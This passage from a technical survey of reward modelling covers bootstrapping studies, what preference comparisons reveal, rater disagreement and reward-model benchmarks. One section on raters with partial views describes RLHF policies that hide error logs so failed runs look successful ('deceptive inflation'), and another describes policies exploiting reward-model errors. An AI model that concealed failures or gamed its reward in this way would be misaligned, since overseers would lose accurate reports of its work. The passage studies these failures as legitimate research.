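- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency: the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that fits *them* best.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and so measures how well the judge's weighting matches the right one.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum of these cues can't express.

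A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and uses nothing outside its equation, so its validity is just $G R_e$. It outperforms the judge when removing the judge's inconsistency helps more than losing the knowledge in $C$ hurts. Goldberg's averages were $G = 0.68$, $R_e = 0.46$, $R_s = 0.77$ and $C = 0.08$. The first two multiply to 0.31, the validity of the typical model. The clinicians' inconsistency reduces this to 0.24, and their extra knowledge adds back about 0.05, which matches their measured validity of 0.28 apart from rounding. The clinicians would have matched their models if $C$ had been about 0.13.

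A statistical model of a judge can predict better than the judge because it leaves out the judge's random errors. Suppose an admissions tutor rates applicants by adding up two test marks, and these totals have a standard deviation of 4 points. The tutor's moods add an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. The variances add (16 + 9 = 25), so the ratings have a standard deviation of 5, and the tutor's consistency, the correlation between ratings and totals, is 4/5, or 0.8. If the totals correlate 0.6 with students' later success, the tutor's ratings correlate 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A regression on several hundred ratings would average out the moods and recover the tutor's rule almost exactly, so its predictions would have a correlation close to 0.60 with success.

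Now suppose that the tutor has no moods but always favours long application letters, and that length is unrelated to marks or success. If this habit also adds a spread of 3 points, the tutor's validity is again 0.48. A regression that includes letter length as a cue copies the habit exactly, so its validity is 0.48 too. If the researcher leaves length out, the regression treats its effect as noise and its validity is 0.60. The researcher can't do the same for a reward model that reads the whole answer, because the model then has access to the answer's length.

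Consulting more tutors wouldn't help if they all liked long letters. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a real case from 1917, in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions had little to do with the actual yield, because the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Armstrong also mentions experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising findings, and remarks that researchers with new findings should hope that reviewing stays unreliable. (Researchers have since fitted language models to journals' decisions.)

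The equation counts every departure from a weighted sum as inconsistency, even when the judge is faithfully following a complicated rule. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show people the same case twice. In one study that Armstrong cites, loan officers who judged ten companies a second time gave the same answer 89% of the time, so some of the inconsistency is real.

### How large the gain is

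In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the theory with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Bootstrapping should therefore be safe to use even when the true outcome is unknown or vague, which is when people most need it.

Later reviews mostly agree that models of judges are slightly more accurate than the judges themselves. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers (the version published in 2008 counts 249). On average, judges had a validity of 0.55 and their models 0.64. The models' figure is probably a little high, because the calculation doesn't test them on new cases. The average gain was 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. Experts seemed to know more that the equations left out, since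 their average $C$ was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find the cues for themselves (0.05) than when researchers supplied them (0.10).

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges got feedback during the task, since people seldom get it in real life. Across 52 tasks, the models' average gain over the judges was 0.07. The average was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and individual tasks ranged from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.73. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 tasks as wins for the models in the text, but their task-by-task results show 35 wins, six ties and 11 losses.

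When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected the results from 44 of the tasks for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts gained more than novices. The two reviews also share many studies. It seems fairly safe to say that a model usually does at least as well as the person it copies, but not that models help novices more than experts.

### Random weights did about as well

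The psychologist Robyn Dawes at first gave the usual explanation of bootstrapping, that experts apply valid principles poorly and the model extracts those principles. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, retracted this explanation, writing "I was wrong". Perhaps any weighted sum would beat the experts, even if its weights did not come from them.

To find out, a research assistant put all the cues on a common scale and drew their weights at random, keeping only the direction right, so that a better exam result always counted in a student's favour. Dawes generated 10,000 of these models for each set of data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives the average validities:

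| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
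| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row. Random weights beat them in three rows and lost in two, so the 1979 description of random weights as doing "about as well" is fairer than the 1972 claim that they did better. The evidence is also a bit thinner than five rows suggest. Both groups of judges in the second and third rows were predicting the grades of the same 90 students. In the last row, the experimenters had calculated each ellipse's value from a formula that treated its three features alike, so equal weights were bound to do well. (Dawes also made a small slip in reporting that 26 of Goldberg's 29 models beat their clinicians. Goldberg's own results show 25.)

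Random weights work because weighted sums of the same cues tend to be similar, provided each cue's weight has the same sign in every sum. For two unrelated cues, $X$ and $Y$, on the same scale, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though the first gives $Y$ twice the weight of $X$ and the second does the reverse. If the cues themselves have a correlation of 0.5, as exam results might, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. Near the best weights, changing the weights hardly changes the predictions. Dawes called this a "flat maximum", a term he borrowed from other researchers.

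So Goldberg's result can't show that a model captured what was special about a clinician's judgement. The model may have predicted better than the clinician simply because it was consistent. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, reached a similar conclusion from three datasets covering 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership, and then given an overall rating. Combining the seven ratings with random weights reliably predicted job performance better than the overall ratings did, as long as every candidate got the same weights. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range that the researchers got by drawing new random weights for every candidate.

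Even a model with random weights needs someone with expertise to choose the cues, measure them and know whether a higher value is good or bad. In a study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find into an overall judgment.

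A reward model that reads raw text gets no list of cues, so it has to learn from the comparisons what the rater is looking for. The equations in these experiments didn't have to learn this, because people had already identified the cues. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a model can be more consistent than its rater, but little evidence for claim (b), that a rater's comparisons contain enough information to recover the rater's standards.

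### No diagnosis to check against, and no one gaming the score

Goldberg meant bootstrapping for situations in which nobody knows the right answers, but he could test it only where he had the diagnoses. No such record exists for a rater's values, so consistency ($R_s$) is the only term in the lens equation that researchers can calculate. If the model disagrees with the rater, it may have corrected a lapse of attention or missed something the rater cares about. Asking the rater again helps distinguish these cases, because a lapse probably won't recur. It doesn't help distinguish a real preference from a habit of favouring long answers, because the habit will recur just as reliably.

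These studies come closest to a reward model's situation when they measure accuracy against another person's judgement. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks were of this kind, and the average gain in those four was 0.03.

The other difference is that nobody was producing patients or students to get high scores from the equations. Meehl had worried about "broken leg" cues. A model that predicts races from past form will ignore a horse's broken leg, which anyone at the track could see. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that no researchers had found this to be a serious problem, but the cases in these studies had not been chosen for their high scores. A policy in training searches for whatever the model scores highly, and a flat maximum does not make errors in the model's weights harmless under that search. Suppose the rater's standard is $2X + Y$, the model has learned $X + 2Y$, and the policy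 has 10 units of effort to divide between $X$ and $Y$. It will put all 10 into $Y$, which scores 10 by the rater's standard, whereas putting them all into $X$ would have scored 20.

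## Mathematical results on what comparisons reveal

Suppose one rater values three chatbot answers at 1, 2 and 3, and another values the same answers at 1, 2 and 300. If both always choose the answer they value more, they will make identical choices however many pairs they see. A developer can therefore learn only the order of the answers from perfectly consistent comparisons. Claim (b) is that comparisons carry enough information to recover a rater's standards. Whether it holds depends on how much of the value function the developer needs and what they can safely assume about the rater's errors.

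### Strength of preference comes from inconsistency

The Bradley–Terry model infers distances from how often the rater contradicts themselves. If A beats B 73% of the time, the gap between their scores is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

If B also beats C 73% of the time, A is about 2.0 ahead of C, and the model predicts A will beat C 88% of the time. Researchers can test this prediction, because the first two percentages don't guarantee it. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 89% from the same figures, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here.

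Other patterns of error matter more. If a rater always knows which answer is better but hits the wrong button 27% of the time, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons still gets the order right and puts neighbouring answers about 0.7 apart, but those gaps would be the same even if the rater thought C was a disaster. Rarer careless answers mainly distort the large gaps. If a rater answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the unmodified Bradley–Terry formula estimates a true gap of 5 as 2.8 and a true gap of 10 as 2.9.

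A value function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that comparisons from a rater who makes Bradley–Terry errors reveal more than comparisons from a rater who makes none. With unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, the noisy rater's choices determine the reward for everything that can happen, whereas the perfect rater's choices determine only how the stretches rank. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form and on seeing each pair many times.

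Asking raters about gambles can measure the strength of their preferences without relying on their errors. If a rater is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B's value lies halfway between the other two. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices reveal the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes, even if the rater never makes a mistake. These questions are hard for raters, though, because preference reversals are common with gambles.

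### When the order is enough

The distances between a reward model's scores don't matter for some purposes, such as best-of-N sampling. A model that scores three answers 1, 2 and 300 picks the same one as a model that scores them 1, 2 and 3. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is optional for this job, and that an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether each answer won or lost its comparison is enough. They assume only that raters are right at least half the time, and more often as the gap in value grows. Under that assumption, a model that predicts the labels accurately enough also puts most pairs in the right order.

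Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have little data per answer. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 chatbots. In a typical reward-model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so 10,000 answers yield 5,000 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ answers takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, or about 92,000 for 10,000 answers. A reward model therefore has to apply what it learns from one answer to similar ones, so even its ranking of answers depends on which ones it treats as similar.

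How accurately a reward model must learn the scores depends on how closely matched the answers are. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the value a developer loses by always picking the answer with the highest learned score. A thousandfold fall in the model's squared error reduces this bound only tenfold if the best answer often barely beats its rivals, but almost a thousandfold if raters nearly always have a clear favourite. Clear favourites therefore help a developer find the best answer, even though near-unanimous choices give little information about how much better it is.

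Knowing the order in which a rater ranks outcomes isn't enough to choose between actions when the outcomes are uncertain. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the prize is worth 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. In both cases, the rater prefers winning to safety and safety to losing. A chatbot faces a similar choice when it can either guess or admit that it doesn't know. Raters may all prefer a right guess to an admission and an admission to a wrong guess, but that order doesn't determine how confident the chatbot should be before it guesses.

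The distances between scores also matter when developers use the KL penalty, because training then trades off a higher score against staying close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and the penalty's strength is 1. If their scores differ by one point, the policy with the highest penalised reward gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If they differ by three points, it does so 95% of the time, even though the ranking is the same.

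### Which label noise shrinks with more data

Label noise is any gap between the recorded choice and what the rater values. There are at least four kinds, and only one of them reliably averages out.

| Kind | Example | Effect of more comparisons | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A tired rater clicks the wrong answer | The errors average out | More comparisons |
| Systematic bias | A rater favours long answers, whatever is in them | The bias remains | Evidence about which influences the rater would stand by |
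| Disagreement between raters | One rater wants detail and another wants brevity | The overall split becomes clear, but not how much each side cares | Recording who judged, and by what standard |
| Facts the rater could not see | A program crashes after the rater has approved it | The error remains | Showing the facts, or modelling what the rater saw |

Suppose the true gap between two answers is 1.0. If the rater's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.22 after 100 comparisons and about 0.02 after 10,000. If the better answer is also longer and the rater's preference for length adds 0.5 to the gap, the estimate converges to 1.5 instead, just as the regression reproduced the admissions tutor's preference for long letters.

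Even random errors can lead a reward model to rank options wrongly if they affect some options differently from others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank options correctly if the errors in how raters value them are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. They also simulated a case that breaks this condition. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth exactly their number, while the others were equally likely to be worth twice their number or nothing. The option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons. The option 0.7 wins about 80%, so it gets a higher score despite being worth less.

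### When raters disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. Another is the quality the rater happens to be thinking about, so hidden context can cause problems even if one person provides all the labels.

If every pair is equally common in the data, Bradley–Terry scores provably rank the options by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, an option's Borda count amounts to the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

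Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. A majority prefers A to B, but the fitted score puts B first:

| Comparison | Raters who make this choice | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
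| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model reproduces each answer's overall win rate but gets all three pairs wrong. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 40%. Whether B is better on average depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which the comparisons don't show. If the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, then B averages 0.94 and A only 0.60. But if the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, then A averages 0.96 and B only 0.46. Both cases produce exactly the same comparisons if everyone always chooses the option they value more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

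They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises American school students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. The reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that include this information, even though leaving it out harms poorer students far more than reading it would inconvenience the others.

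The Borda count also lets raters gain by lying. In the example with three answers, the 60% could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues respond by training the reward model to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context may have affected the ratings. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without giving the model labels for which standard applied. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. One version of their model reduced this to 13% when they judged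 each answer by the bottom end of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. When they didn't use the bottom end, the same model scored the harmful answer higher for 32% of the prompts. The data showed where the two standards conflicted, but the researchers made the decision to prioritize safety.

### What disagreement can cost

In those examples every rater chose consistently, so nothing in the data showed how much anyone cared. Noisy raters' errors carry information about the strength of their preferences, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this solves only part of the problem. In their model, each person assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where $u$ is the value that person assigns and $k$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences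 in value. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

however many people take part. With $k = 5$, a person who values one option at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5.

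The proof uses a population in which 20% of people value option A at 1 and all the other options at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and the others at 0.1. With $k = 5$, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other option. Yet A is worth 0.20 on average and the others only 0.08. The minority cares ten times as much, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split, because the logistic curve flattens out. With many options, no method that uses only these comparisons can find A except by luck.

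A method that used several comparisons from each person might detect the minority, because the same people would keep choosing A. But the bound still holds for any method that gives little weight to an option that loses to every other option by majority vote, and most well-regarded voting rules do that.

Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Its worst-case distortion grows at least about twice as fast with $k$ as the minimum does, and can grow exponentially when the KL divergence is limited. In their construction, nearly all the comparisons involve a popular option, C, so the reward model's scores for A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. Most people like A a little and B not at all, but a tiny minority loves B just enough for it to beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never produces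 C, the KL limit keeps the policy from moving to C, and it settles on B instead, although A is worth far more on average.

This is a worst case, and it depends on raters comparing a mix of answers very different from what the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the outcome can be when the two mixes are the same, which is closer to how developers usually collect comparisons.

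### Predicting choices without a score

Much of this trouble comes from forcing all the choices onto one scale. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces the idea of a single scale to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that a person's preferences fit on one scale if they satisfy a few conditions, such as transitivity. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. This seems too strong for a careful individual, since psychologists have found it hard to get people to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

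A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

A model that takes both answers as input and predicts the choice directly can learn these majorities exactly. But it provides no score to maximise, so developers need another goal for the policy. Nash learning from human feedback, one of the methods that Gölz and colleagues analyse, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat more than half the time. That policy gives each answer a third of the time in the circular example and always gives A in the earlier example with a 60% majority.

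Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, whichever pairs the raters compared and however strict the KL limit is. This is because the Nash policy at least ties with the best policy, and the average values of two tied policies can differ only by a limited amount. But in the population where 20% of people love A, every option ties with every other, so Nash learning cannot find A either.

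Dropping the score also leaves a developer unable to tell how good an answer is without something to compare it with. And always choosing A gives 40% of people their last choice, which might be better or worse than giving everyone B.

### What raters judge when they watch a clip

Clips of behaviour raise a further problem because they usually stop before the task is over. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues think that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. For example, suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts no preference, but most people would surely choose the first.

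Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the amount by which the robot's actions reduce the best total it could have achieved. When chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = \text{best total from the start} - (\text{reward in the clip} + \text{best total from the end})$$

At the start, the best total is −5. The robot that walks towards the goal collects −2 and can get at best −3 from there, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The robot that walks away also collects −2, but it ends up seven steps from the goal and can get at best −7 from there, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

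Under the usual model, comparisons can also fail to identify what the robot should do. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length. But if the robot loses a point at each step, adding 2 means it earns a point instead, and it does best by never reaching the goal. Comparing clips of different lengths would fix this, and the positive result of Skalse and colleagues relies on such comparisons. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, choices based on regret identify the best policies without comparing clips of different lengths.

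They also tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. The regret model predicted the choices slightly better. It gave the actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing (average losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). With enough data, both models led to near-optimal policies, and the regret model more often did so with less data. But the regret model assumes that raters recognise good decisions, which may not hold for difficult tasks.

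*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the usual method can work even if people judge by regret. A model fitted to such choices learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. Using that quantity as a reward is technically a mistake, but it leads to the same best policies and makes training easier because the policy gets immediate credit for good decisions. The risk is that errors in the learned scores can give a positive total to a sequence of actions that ends where it began, so the policy can gain more reward by repeating it.

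The distinction disappears when a rater compares single chatbot answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing comes after them. It matters in longer conversations, where a rater might prefer a clarifying question for the answer it will make possible.

The rater may also be wrong about what will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a rater who wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so the rater prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A system that interprets these preferences using the true layout, as if the rater knew it, will infer that something on the left is valuable.

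Marklund and Van Roy instead model the rater as adding the reward in the clip to their own, possibly wrong, estimate of what will follow. Fitting both parts together makes it possible to attribute the rater's fondness for the left to a mistaken forecast. They prove that this recovers the rater's goals if the choices between clips match the futures that the rater imagines. The method handles mistaken beliefs about the world, but it would treat a weakness for long answers as a goal, because that weakness doesn't come from a forecast.

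### When the rater cannot see everything

In cases like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, raters judge what they believe happened from what they saw. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that under certain conditions RLHF is then guaranteed to produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is (deceptive inflation), goes out of its way to make a good impression (overjustification), or both.

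Suppose a rater sees only a program's error log, values success at 10 and failure at 0, and believes a run with a clean log has a 90% chance of having succeeded. The rater then values a clean log at 9. If a policy fails and hides the error messages, the rater values the run at 9 when its outcome is worth 0, and further comparisons by the same rater won't reveal the mistake.

The proposed fix is to model what the rater saw. A developer who knows about the 90% can treat approval of a clean log as approval of a 90% chance of success. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the rater's values completely, apart from a constant, but that ambiguity remains in other realistic cases. If the rater only ever judges clean logs, a value of 9 could equally come from someone who values success at 10 and failure at 0 or from someone who values both at 9. The developer could find out which by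 showing the rater some visible failures. The developer also has to know what the rater believes, which may be no easier to find out than what the rater values.

### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Some ambiguity remains even if the rater sees everything and makes exactly the errors the model assumes. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 10 points for reaching a door, and another gives it 5 points halfway there and 5 at the door. If raters only compare complete runs from the same starting point, and points count equally whenever they arrive, the raters' choices will fit both reward functions equally well. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity is harmless, because moving reward earlier or later in this way doesn't change which policies are best. They argue that ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the data give different results for the task at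 hand.

Reward models that fit the same comparisons may rank outcomes differently if the task changes. Comparisons place no limits on the reward for events that can't happen during training. If a robot learns in a simulation in which vases never break, a reward model that fits every comparison could give a broken vase any score. That score does no harm in the simulation, but it could lead the robot to break vases in a real house.

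Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces ambiguity about the reward function if each source settles something the other leaves open. However, most of the sources they examined leave similar things open in a fixed environment, so collecting comparisons in several environments may help more.

### Separating values from mistakes

The last problem is that comparisons cannot separate a rater's values from their mistakes and habits. A rater who always picks the longer answer may value length, may value brevity and choose wrongly every time, or may care about neither and pick the longer answer out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can show which is correct.

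Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any account of what the person wants. Any policy someone chose on that person's behalf might turn out to be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

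Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with such problems, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. A person who pursues a goal competently has almost the same description as one who pursues the opposite goal and always fails, since the second needs little more than two added minus signs. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer than either, because it has to include each bias and its strength. For example, it would have to explain why, in the experiments where irrelevant digits changed people's offers, the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

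Armstrong and Mindermann answer that developers need normative assumptions, which concern what people value or what counts as a mistake and don't come from observing behaviour. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree on when somebody is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model also includes a normative assumption, that people choose the better option more often than not. This rules out the rater who values brevity and always gets it wrong, so the theorem doesn't make reward modelling hopeless.

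The assumption is too crude to settle the more ordinary question of whether a rater who often favours long answers values the detail or is just impressed by length. A developer could ask the rater to choose between a padded answer and a shorter one with the same content, then point out the padding and ask whether they stand by their choice. The developer would then be trusting the rater's judgement on reflection over their first choice, which is itself a normative assumption. People's views of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

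A model can predict a rater's choices without identifying what the rater values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who predicts a person's behaviour perfectly can't tell from that behaviour alone what the person wants. Prediction is enough for a developer who only needs to know which answer the rater will pick, but not for one who trains a policy on the model's scores. If the rater tends to pick longer answers, the policy will learn to write longer answers whether or not the rater values length.

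## Tests of how well models predict human choices

Researchers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training and measure how often it picks the answer the rater chose. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

In the 2022 InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues found that two contractors who provided training data agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. Two contractors from a second group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed 77% of the time. To check that the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular people, the researchers split the training contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The resulting reward models matched the choices of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time and those of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time.

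The reward model agreed with a contractor it had never learned from almost as often as another contractor would have, so on this measure it could nearly have replaced any one contractor. Whether 70% agreement is low for a model that is about to take over the job depends on why the contractors disagreed with each other.

### What a 70% match means

Suppose every pair has a right answer, every rater finds it with the same probability $a$ on every pair, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement of 73% means that

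$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. Each rater is right about 84% of the time. A perfect model would therefore match a single rater's label only 84% of the time, because the other 16% of labels are wrong.

Now take a model that is right with probability $m$ and whose mistakes are independent of the rater's. If it matches 70% of labels, then

$$m\,a + (1-m)(1-a) = 0.70$$

and $m \approx 0.80$. A model that seems to fail on three pairs in ten is wrong on only two in ten, which is slightly worse than a contractor. It is easy to mistake the 73% agreement between raters for the highest score a model could get. But a model that makes fewer slips than its raters can score above 73%, just as Goldberg's equations outperformed the clinicians they copied.

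All of this depends on the assumptions, and other explanations for the same 73% and 70% lead to quite different conclusions:

| Why raters disagree | Highest possible match with one label | What a 70% match implies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every pair | 84% | The model is right on about 80% of pairs |
| 54% of pairs are toss-ups and raters are unanimous on the rest | 73% | The model is right on about 93% of the pairs that have an answer |
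| Each rater has fixed tastes that differ from the others', and the model knows who is judging | 100% | The model misreads the rater on 30% of pairs |

The model in the second row is almost as good as it could be, while the one in the third could still improve a lot. Asking the same rater about the same pair twice helps to distinguish these cases. Raters who make mistakes or choose at random will contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, while raters with fixed tastes will repeat their choices.

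Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal a bias that all raters share, and such a bias can make the better model look worse. Suppose all raters always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs. A model that always picks the longer answer agrees with the raters 100% of the time, while a model that always picks the better answer agrees with them only 80% of the time.

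### Correct answers and good writing

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which is widely used, contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. A model that beat each bad answer 90% of the time, independently, would beat all three only 73% of the time.

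The sixth area, "Ties", uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red to blue. Ordinary comparisons can't test this because one answer is always marked as better.

Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor. Skywork-Reward-V2, the family of open reward models that Amazon's team used for Rufus-Air, later reached about 84% with one of its larger versions. That is a strong result, but it says little about taste. Malik and colleagues mostly decided which answer was good by checking it, for example with a program that tests whether the answer obeys an instruction, or by having other AI models look for errors. A high score means that a reward model can spot an answer with something wrong with it. (Nor does accuracy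 on a benchmark settle how a reward model will behave once a policy is training against it.)

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to test how well models predict people's taste in creative writing, separately from how well they detect errors. Their benchmark has 1,800 pairs of pieces in English and Chinese, across eight genres. The two pieces in each pair are similar in length and equally free of mistakes, and people had judged which was better. Standard reward models, which output a single number, chose the piece people preferred 52.7% of the time on average. General-purpose language models asked to choose averaged 53.9%. Reward models that write out an analysis of both pieces before choosing did much better, with a top score of 81.8%.

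The comparison doesn't establish that a model has to reason about writing in order to judge it, because the models differed in their training data as well as their format. Some of the general-purpose models also reason before they answer, and as a group they did little better than guessing. Results for a single model also varied a great deal from genre to genre.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison. It uses pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to the same prompt, with readers' votes showing which story people preferred. It trained both ordinary reward models that output a score and ones that give their verdict as text on about 44,000 of these pairs. Both kinds picked the preferred story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without this training. So a single score can capture a good deal of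 a crowd's taste in fiction if the reward model learns from that crowd. The poor results in *Beyond Correctness* may owe more to what the scoring models had learned from than to the lack of written reasoning.

Reddit votes record what many readers liked, and a model can predict them without information about what any one reader values.

### Judging research proposals

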